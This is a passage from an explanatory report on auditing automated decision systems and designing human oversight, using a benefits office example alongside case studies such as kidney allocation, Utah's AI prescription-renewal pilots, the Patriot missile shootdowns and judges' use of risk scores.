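The best measure is usually blind re-decision, in which experts decide a sample of claims afresh without seeing the machine's answer or each other's, and a third person settles disagreements. This is expensive, and the results are only as reliable as the experts. Suppose caseworkers who err on 4% of claims audit 299 decisions by a flawless machine, with one caseworker checking each decision. They will report about 12 errors that the machine didn't make. An office can't show that a machine is 99% accurate by comparing it with answers that are 96% accurate, so it may have to spend most of its audit budget on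 making those answers more accurate.

### Outcomes nobody sees

For some decisions, an organisation can check only some of the machine's predictions against what happened. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges released, and they differ from those jailed in ways that may be missing from the file, such as whether their family came to the hearing. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A machine can look well calibrated on everyone with a known outcome and still be badly wrong about the people whose detention it recommends.

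They proposed a partial solution that uses differences between judges. Courts often assign cases more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Researchers can take the defendants whom lenient judges released and have the machine select the riskiest for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. They can then compare how often the remaining defendants failed to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge did. This is a fair test for defendants about whom judges disagree, but it can't test the machine's decisions about those whom every judge jails.

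Selective labels are a smaller problem in a benefits office than in bail decisions. The office doesn't automatically learn which refused claimants were eligible, but it can find out by reopening a random sample of refusals. The sample has to include decisions the machine made with high confidence, because those skip review and otherwise produce no evidence. A court could not so easily release a random sample of high-risk defendants, so an organisation may be unable to prove that the machine's confidence is earned in bail decisions, however much data it collects.

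### How many decisions to audit

Suppose the office wants to show that the machine is wrong on fewer than 1% of rent claims from employed tenants. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions would all prove right is 0.99 to the power n. That chance drops below 5% at n = 299. So if caseworkers audit 299 decisions and find no error, the office can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. (This "confidence" describes the strength of the audit, and has nothing to do with the machine's confidence in a claim.) One error makes the task considerably longer:

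| Error rate to rule out | Audited decisions needed with no errors | With one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At £40 a review, 299 audits cost about £12,000. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% would occupy all five of the office's reviewers for almost two months. No finite number of clean audits can show that the rate is zero, as Lonkar also proves.

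These are minimum numbers, and a good machine will often fail a test this small. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without a mistake. With 2,000 audits, the office can allow up to 12 errors and still rule out a rate of 1%, and the same machine would pass almost four times in five. Auditing only the minimum saves money on the audit, but the office will probably keep paying for reviews it doesn't need.

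The arithmetic holds only if the office chooses the claims at random and fixes their number in advance. Otherwise an auditor could keep checking until the figures happen to look good, and stop there. The claims must also be independent. Lonkar points out that several invoices from one supplier are not independent observations, and the same is true of fifty claims that one advice charity filled in with the same template. The 299 audits cover only one class of claims. To show the same thing separately for ten groups of claimants, the office needs 299 clean audits for each group, or 2,990 in total.

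### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An audit of one fixed class can show whether its error rate is under a limit. More often, an office wants to know how low it can set the case threshold while keeping errors under that limit. If it tries many thresholds on the same audited claims and keeps the one that looks best, it will tend to choose one that did well by chance. Two related statistical methods avoid this.

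*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) treats every candidate threshold as a claim the office has to prove. Before looking at the results, the office sets an error limit, such as 1% of the decisions that skip review, and lists its thresholds from strictest to loosest. It then tests each threshold in order by calculating how likely it would be to find as few errors as it did if the true rate were 1%. If that probability is below 5%, the threshold passes and the office tests the next one, stopping at the first failure.

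| Threshold | Audited claims above it | Errors found | Probability of so few errors at a true rate of 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 2 | 1% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 1,200 | 5 | 2% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 11 | 18% | Fail |

The office should use a threshold of 0.97. At 0.95 the observed error rate was 0.73%, which is under the limit, but a machine whose true error rate is over the limit could easily have produced the same result.

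*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler calculation. The office counts a loss of 1 for each audited claim that would both skip review and be wrong, and 0 for every other claim. With n audited claims, it picks the lowest threshold at which the number of losses plus one, divided by n + 1, is no more than the limit. For 1,999 audited claims and a limit of 1%, that allows 19 losses. The method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold gets stricter, which holds here because a stricter threshold only moves claims into review. The guarantee is weaker than that of *Learn then Test*, which limits the chance that this particular office has chosen a bad threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* keeps the error rate within the limit only on average, over all the samples the office might have drawn.

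Neither method needs the machine's confidence to be calibrated. If the scores are poor, the method sets a very strict threshold, so the office reviews more claims but stays within its error limit. But both methods assume that future claims come from the same mixture as the audited ones, so the guarantee no longer holds once a new back-pay rule takes effect. The guarantee also covers all claims together, so self-employed people could account for most of the permitted errors unless the office runs the procedure separately for them.

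If no threshold passes, the machine is not qualified to decide any claims in the class without review, and the office shouldn't keep relaxing the limit until one does. The machine may still be accurate, because it can fail the test for lack of evidence. If only 200 audited claims scored above 0.99, even a perfect record on them would not rule out a true error rate of 1.5%. The office can collect more evidence and test again on fresh claims.

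### The kidney study

Pollack and colleagues combined a statistical test with a check on what the machine had learned. Under American rules, each donated kidney is offered to patients one at a time, in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover are never transplanted, often because they deteriorate while offers are refused or go unanswered. The organisation placing a kidney can depart from this order and look for someone who will accept it quickly, but this passes over patients who were next in line. The researchers built a system to recommend, for each kidney, whether to keep to the order.

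The researchers assigned a loss of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the sequence and 0.5 to removing an easy-to-place one. Given these losses, a kidney should stay in the sequence if its chance of acceptance within 100 offers is at least two-thirds. They estimated that chance with two models, a decision tree and a list of 80 rules taken from a larger model, so that a person can read the reason for every recommendation. They trained both models on 100,674 kidneys, then used another 21,573 to calculate a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate of the kidneys each rule covers.

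A model certified an action only if the whole interval was above or below two-thirds. For example, kidneys with very poor quality scores and heavy scarring had an acceptance rate between 3% and 7%, so the tree certified taking them out of the sequence. For another group, the interval ran from 49% to 71%, so the tree abstained.

The researchers tested the system on another 21,574 kidneys. Both models certified the same action for 79.4% of them, and only one model certified an action for a further 14.2%. The system accepted either result as sufficient, so it resolved 93.5% of cases. It deferred the other 6.5%, where the models both abstained or contradicted each other.

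A certified action can still be wrong for an individual kidney, because the interval describes a group of kidneys. If 60% of a group are accepted early, and the researchers know that figure precisely, the system certifies taking the whole group out of the sequence, although this is unnecessary for 60% of them. That choice still has the lower expected loss under the assumed losses. Accuracy was 85% where both models certified an action, but only 57% where the tree alone did and 61% where the rule list alone did. On the deferred kidneys, a more complex model that stood in for a human reviewer reached 70%. The system therefore kept some cases that were harder than the ones it deferred. Requiring both models to agree would have been safer, and would still have resolved almost four-fifths of the kidneys.

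The next step was an audit. Reading 21,574 cases would be impractical, but the certified decisions rested on only 113 rules. An AI agent built on GPT-6 compared each rule with 20 medical sources it had chosen itself. It provisionally kept 62 rules, referred 43 to physicians, and proposed reversing eight. All eight rules would have taken kidneys out of the sequence. Six concerned donors with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that raises creatinine in the blood. Doctors have tended to refuse such kidneys, so the models learned to predict refusal, but recent studies suggest that selected kidneys of this kind can last as long as others.

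If the agent was right, 81.0% of all the kidneys remain eligible for automation, down from 93.5%. A larger sample would not have exposed the rules it removed, because they predicted past behaviour well and the objection was to the behaviour itself. The agent also flagged 32% of the kidneys that only one model had certified, compared with 10% of those that both had certified. The audit's weakness is that the agent wrote its own criteria and the researchers, who describe the audit as exploratory, had told it to look at the creatinine rules first. An organisation would want transplant doctors to review the 113 rules before relying on the 81% figure.

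The possible benefit is large. The system would have flagged 70% of the better-quality kidneys that were historically discarded, and the researchers estimate that about 3,700 of the kidneys unused in 2023 could have been candidates for faster placement. The data can't show whether patients would have accepted them, which is another selective-labels problem. The test kidneys also came from the same years as the training kidneys, so the results don't show how well the system would work when acceptance rates next drop.

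### Ending review in stages

Even after a machine passes an office's tests on old claims, the office still hasn't seen it work on new ones. The office can meet the release threshold gradually by reducing human review a little at each stage and keeping the ability to restore it.

The safest way to start is with a silent trial. The machine decides each incoming claim, nobody sees its answer, and caseworkers decide as usual. Afterwards the office compares the two sets of decisions, and a panel settles any differences. The trial puts no claimant at risk and gives a blind comparison at little extra cost.

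In the next stage, the machine's decisions become the official ones, but a caseworker reviews each before it takes effect. In January 2026, for example, Utah began letting an AI system made by the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go out immediately and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any stage, and the system must refer cases with conflicting information.

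That review plan lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, without saying what figure is good enough. As written, it sets a number of cases to review more than a standard the AI must meet before review ends. The 250 patients are also spread over 192 drugs, so the system could leave the first stage with hardly any reviewed renewals for many of them. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a stricter rule of 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the 250 in the agreement refers to patients.

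The early results show why a pass mark matters. The pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Including cases where a second doctor approved after the first had asked for more information raises the figure to 97%, but a second opinion used in this way can only raise the score. The doctors also worked for the company and were judging work the AI had already done, so this was not a blind re-decision. In a presentation, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that a third party had begun an independent evaluation. When the AI declined to renew, the doctors thought it too cautious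 31% of the time.

Utah's second agreement of this kind, with a company called Legion that renews psychiatric medicines, does set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, followed by monthly random samples. Doctronic's early results would have missed the first mark on either count. Even Legion's marks prove less than they appear to, because a system could pass the first with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of 3.6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would require no more than one disagreement in the 250.

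Sampled review can become too thin without anyone noticing. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it would check 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires doctors to review every decision for the 1,000 patients in that stage. If each patient had one renewal, a 10% sample would be 100 decisions, and finding no errors in them would rule out only error rates above 3%.

Germany has made sampling a permanent legal requirement. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* explains that German tax offices have been able to issue assessments without an official's involvement since 2017, but an official must check any return the software flags as risky. The Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) confirms that low-risk cases may be fully automated. Section 88 of the German Fiscal Code also requires officials to fully examine a sufficient number of randomly selected cases, regardless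 of how the software rates their risk. It also requires regular checks on whether the system is meeting its aims.

The randomly selected cases are the most important evidence, because only they can reveal what the risk software misses. They can also reveal mistakes in the taxpayer's favour, which nobody appeals. That fits the duty in section 85 of LawEuro's *The Fiscal Code of Germany* to ensure that taxes are neither understated nor levied unjustly. But the statute doesn't specify how many cases are sufficient, and the software's technical details are kept secret to prevent evasion. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the sample would detect an error rate of 1% or only one of 10%.

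Once a class of claims reaches the last stage, a supervisor monitors the flow of claims and caseworkers continue to audit a random sample indefinitely. The office should write down in advance what will bring back full review. A change in the rules, a new version of the model or a new kind of claimant should do so whatever the error rate. The office can also set a limit on errors. Suppose caseworkers audit 300 released claims a month, and full review returns if they find five or more errors. If the true error rate stays at 0.5%, the audit will trigger a false alarm in about one month in fifty. If the rate jumps to 3%, the audit has about a 95% chance of restoring review in the first month. If it rises only to 1%, the chance is about 18% each month, so the office should also add up its results over several months.

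Random samples of ordinary cases won't reveal what happens when people try to trick the machine. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy) reported no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found weaknesses by deliberately attacking the system. In April the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. News From The States reported that the state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, and that it said it could change or cancel the programme if the system missed safety benchmarks. Under the agreement, either side can end the pilot at any time for any reason. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually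 run without human review.

A right to restore review is of little use without enough reviewers. If the benefits office releases all 9,000 of its simple claims from review and a trigger is met in May, its five reviewers could check only 1,600 of them that month, even if they did nothing else. The office would then have to delay thousands of payments or keep issuing decisions it has just found unreliable. It would do better to release claims in classes small enough that its staff could resume reviewing any one of them.

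## What can a human do in the loop, and what on the loop?

A person can act on an automated decision before it takes effect, during a delay before it goes out, or after someone complains. When they act and what power they have determine which errors they can catch. In the benefits office, a proper review takes 30 minutes, and the five reviewers together have 800 working hours a month. The table compares eight designs against those 800 hours.

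| Design | When the person acts | What the person can do | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | Before it takes effect | Approve or override | 5,000 hours |
| Decide deferred cases | Before they take effect | Make the decision | 800 hours for 1,600 cases |
| Second decision-maker | Before it takes effect, without seeing the machine's answer | Disagree, which brings in a colleague | About 5,400 hours |
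| Veto window | During a fixed delay | Stop a decision that would otherwise go out | 160 hours for 320 files |
| Alarms | When software flags a claim | Open the file and override | 675 hours for 1,350 alarms |
| Sampled audit | After it takes effect | Reopen the claim | 150 hours for 300 files |
| Stop control | At any time | Halt the machine | Almost none until someone uses it |
| Appeal | After the claimant objects | Replace the decision | Depends on the number of appeals |

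### In the loop

Only a person who reviews every decision has a chance of catching every kind of error, including the ones the machine makes with high confidence. The office can't do this properly, because its reviewers have 48,000 minutes a month, which gives each of 10,000 claims 4.8 minutes. In that time a caseworker can read the machine's summary and click a button, but she probably can't check the cook's large payslip against the cook's earnings for the rest of the year.

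Caseworkers can do more good by spending the same hours on fewer claims. Suppose the machine defers the 1,000 difficult claims, which contain 410 of its 500 errors. If caseworkers with 30 minutes per file still get a tenth of these claims wrong, they remove 310 errors in 500 hours. Reviewing every claim for under five minutes each would take 800 hours, and would have to remove 62% of the machine's errors to match that. But deferral misses the errors the machine makes with high confidence, so no caseworker would have opened the cook's file if the machine had scored her refusal at 0.99.

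The office can also use blind re-decision on live claims, with a colleague settling any disagreement between caseworker and machine before the decision takes effect. This resembles the parallel "four-eyes principle" that the EDPS describes for pairs of officials. If the machine errs on 5% of claims and the caseworker on 4%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 20 claims in 10,000, and they will disagree on 860. But their errors will be related if the caseworker relies on the machine's income figure, so she has to read the payslips herself, which makes this the most expensive design in the table.

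### On the loop

A veto window holds back every decision for, say, two days so that a supervisor can stop it. She can catch any error in a file she opens, but she can read only 16 of the about 500 decisions the office issues each day, so the other claimants wait two days without anyone reviewing their files.

Alarms can direct her to the right files. An alarm that went off whenever a claimant's recorded income tripled in a month would have flagged the cook's back pay. But alarms catch only the kinds of error somebody anticipated, and false alarms quickly use up her time. An alarm that flags 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones would go off 1,350 times a month, and 950 of those would be false alarms.

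Sampled audits can find errors that nobody anticipated, provided the errors are common. An error that affects one claim in a thousand has only a 26% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the machine's confidence is low.

A stop control limits the damage after somebody has found a fault by other means, and it helps only if stopping is safe. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) distinguished processes that can be shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that somebody has to keep stable. She thought a manual shutdown could work if the process could keep running for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong, but that failures within seconds needed an automatic response. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the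 system. Staff in a benefits office have time to work out what is wrong, but stopping the machine still hurts people. While it is off, 500 claims arrive each day and reviewers can decide only 80, so the backlog grows by 420 a day and tenants fall behind on their rent.

An appeal comes last, and by then the cook may have lost her flat. But it can catch an error that no review of the file would reveal, because she can bring new evidence, such as a letter from her employer explaining the back pay.

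### The reviewer's job

Correcting errors, the reviewer's purpose so far in this report, is one of nine jobs that Crootof and colleagues say lawmakers may have in mind when they require a human. It includes fixing factual mistakes, adjusting a general rule to an unusual person, and countering bias. Lawmakers may also want a human to take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the person it affects, or bear responsibility. Other jobs have little to do with the quality of the decision. Lawmakers may require a human to slow the process down, to keep people employed, or to connect the system to its users. They may also want a human there only as proof that somebody did something about automation, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now have this job.

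These jobs need different designs. To correct errors, the office should send caseworkers the claims the machine is least certain about. That does nothing for the dignity of the 8,400 claimants who never reach a person. For them it might be better to have a caseworker phone everyone the machine proposes to refuse, even if she finds few mistakes. If her job is to give reasons, she needs to know why the machine refused the claim, or she will make up a justification afterwards. An office that hasn't chosen among these jobs is likely to give a caseworker an "approve" button and assume she is doing all of them. Nobody can then tell whether she is failing, because the office hasn't defined success.

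Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that 44% of the accusations a human had reviewed were also wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the reviewers helped, but they were plainly missing too many errors. After a lawsuit, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination, though committing to a maximum error rate would have been more useful.

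### The MABA-MABA trap

In the 1950s Paul Fitts listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", to help designers assign each task to the right one. Lawmakers reason similarly when they add a human to make a rigid machine more flexible. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap. Human and machine change how each other works, so the pair can end up with the weaknesses of both. In the benefits office, caseworkers might overturn the machine's refusal of a claimant who writes a moving letter but uphold its refusal of another with identical finances. The office's decisions would then be slower and less consistent than the machine's alone.

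Boeing's 737 Max had an automated system that adjusted its stabiliser. According to the EDPS, Boeing assumed that pilots would manage unusual situations. But Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials contained too little about it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both the software and the plan for what pilots would do when it failed were at fault.

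A human and a machine can also do better together than either does alone. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) describes a 2005 online chess tournament in which two amateurs using computers beat a supercomputer and several teams of grandmasters. The amateurs were weaker at chess than the grandmasters but much better at working with their computers. Lawmakers have tended to ignore this kind of skill. In five case studies, Jones found that when lawmakers simply inserted or removed a human, they made the value they meant to protect more vulnerable.

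### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants and flight decks, explained why a supervisor's job gets harder as the machine improves. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, who get the hardest tasks and lose the practice that the easy ones gave them. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may be a beginner again at running it. Yet she will have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day.

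An organisation may not notice this loss for years, because its first supervisors used to do the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of such people, and that later operators would not have them. A caseworker who has decided ordinary rent claims for ten years can see at a glance that a part-time cook's payslip is too large, but a successor who has seen only the claims that the machine defers may miss it.

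Watching is difficult too. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, and someone then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The job is also contradictory, because an organisation installs a machine that decides better than a person, then has a person check that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

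Unlike plant operators, who watch dials and have seconds to act, caseworkers read files and have days, so the half-hour limit probably applies only to the supervisor watching the daily figures. Loss of practice affects all of them. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Similarly, the office could have its reviewers spend a tenth of their hours deciding ordinary claims from scratch. Those 160 claims a month could also serve as blind re-decisions for the audit. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice, though a manager might well see the reviewers' hours as wasted in a system that seldom fails.

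### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, an American air defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are also many friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step, and after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. The Army also reduced the crews' training and experience.

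In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to cause a disaster eventually. Shots at friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

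On 22 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* says the plane was shot down because it was mistaken for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed. A British ministerial statement in Hansard (2004) also attributed the accident to Patriot's wide criteria for classifying such missiles, and to rules of engagement that gave too little protection to an aircraft without a working identification device.

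The American inquiry concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, 2004), so a human may well have approved the shot at the Tornado. If so, approval was a weak safeguard, because the aircraft was about a minute's flying time away, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and the crew were following a strict computerised procedure that had already misclassified it.

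Commanders then tried to give people time to check a target before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false missile track. A tactical director at battalion level ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the pilot died. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and so didn't realize that his order would let the launchers fire.

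This is a clear example of Bainbridge's ironies. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

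After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get that permission, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from combat. He still supports highly automated operation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. His laboratory's team recommended more effective operator control and more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. Hawley reports that the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training but did not lengthen it substantially.

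### The moral crumple zone

Nobody faced discipline over the Tornado. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases, as The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* recounts, is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators' instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water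 covered the reactor core. When the operators took actions that uncovered the core, it looked like plain human error.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched a faulty navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards, and the crew lost track of which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

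Some people who take the blame deserve it. Crootof and colleagues accept that people can fairly be held responsible for a final decision when they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. One example is a doctor who treats software's advice as one consideration among several. The safety driver in a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a mixed case. She was watching television on her phone, but investigators found that Uber's design did too little to keep her attention on the road.

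When a caseworker in the benefits office approves the refusal of the cook's claim after 4.8 minutes, her name is on the decision. If the cook loses her flat, an inquiry will find that the caseworker could have opened the payslip, even though she couldn't have done so for every claim.

### What a working override needs

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the job. The briefing also says organisations must give reviewers enough time and must not make them fear the consequences of an override.

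Formal authority is the easiest of these to grant, but it may achieve little alone. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

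Reviewers need more information than the machine's conclusion. The cook's caseworker needs the payslips and the calculation that led to the refusal. The EDPS suggests that, when there is time, reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the machine's, so that it doesn't influence them.

Even a small penalty for overriding the machine can discourage people from doing it. If approving a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes a ten-minute form, a caseworker with a daily target will learn to approve doubtful refusals. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference. Managers also need to treat a mistaken approval as seriously as a mistaken override, or caseworkers will find it safer to agree with the machine.

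An organisation can't tell whether an override works by counting how often people use it. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That may be rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would agree just as often with the benefits office's machine, which is right 95% of the time. The office has to check whether the decisions its reviewers override are the ones the machine got wrong.

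Security screening offers one way to do this. Software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. The office could plant files with known errors in the same way. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. The office should therefore tell caseworkers right after each decision which errors it planted.

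A reviewer who overrides the machine should also tell someone who can fix it. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on how a reviewer handles the system and also on relationships among reviewers, developers and the people affected. If the caseworker corrects the cook's claim and tells no one, the machine will misread the next claimant's back pay in the same way.

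## Do human reviewers improve on the machine?

Human reviewers improve on the machine only if they correct more errors than they introduce. This becomes harder as the machine gets more accurate, because most of the decisions they review are already correct, and changing those would introduce errors.

Suppose a decision has two possible outcomes, such as award and refusal. Let m be the probability that the machine is right, a the share of its wrong decisions that reviewers override, and b the share of its right decisions that they override. For each decision they review, they remove a(1 − m) errors on average and add bm. Review therefore reduces errors when

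a/b > m/(1 − m).

If the machine is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 19, so a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. If the machine is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Here are three versions of the benefits office:

| Machine's accuracy | Share of wrong decisions overridden (a) | Share of right decisions overridden (b) | Ratio needed | Actual ratio | Errors after review |
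|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 2% | 19 | 30 | 3.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | 19 | 12 | 6.75% |
| 99% | 60% | 2% | 99 | 30 | 2.4% |

The caseworkers in the first row cut the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. Those in the second row catch just as many of the machine's mistakes, but the office would make fewer errors without them. The third row shows the first team after the office buys a better machine. Their review now more than doubles the error rate, although they are no worse at their job than before.

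Choosing the right files matters as much as choosing good reviewers. The office can review only 1,600 of its 10,000 monthly claims. If it picks them at random, they will contain about 80 errors. The first team fixes 48 of those and creates about 30 new ones. The net gain of 18 correct decisions is worth roughly £35,000, but the reviews cost £64,000.

Now suppose the office picks the 1,600 claims on which the machine is least confident, and that these hold 70% of its 500 errors. The same team fixes 210 errors and creates 25, a net gain worth £370,000. The machine is right on only 78% of these claims, so the ratio needed falls from 19 to 3.6, and even the second team would do more good than harm. (Both teams may override less accurately on hard claims than on easy ones, so the office should measure a and b on the files it actually sends them.)

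Unequal harms also change the condition. Earlier we put the cost of a wrongful refusal at £5,000 and of a wrongful award at £1,000, so a good override of a refusal saves five times what a bad one costs. If the caseworkers review only refusals, and 95% of those are right, they need a ratio of only 3.8. They could make the office's decisions less accurate on average and still do more good than harm.

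### What judges do with risk scores

Much of the field evidence comes from American criminal courts. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores at sentencing, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail. These people are almost identical, so a difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

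The researchers then compared defendants who were eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the reform. Judges had shifted jail time from people with low scores to people with high ones without changing the total. If the scores had helped judges identify risky people, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also report no detectable gain in public safety in the final, published version of the study.

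Part of the explanation is that judges continued to be lenient with young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so the tool gave young defendants high scores, whereas courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. With judges free to depart from it, the rise was four points. These overrides were mistakes if the only aim was to predict crime, but the judges evidently had other aims. The condition for a/b assumes that everyone agrees on what a wrong decision is. Before an office counts its caseworkers' overrides as errors, it should check that the caseworkers are pursuing the same goal the machine was built for.

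Bail is a cleaner test because bail judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

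A judge who often overrides the algorithm may be more lenient than it is, which doesn't make her better or worse at prediction. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been rearrested had the algorithm chosen which 80% to release. To address the selective-labels problem, they used the near-random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

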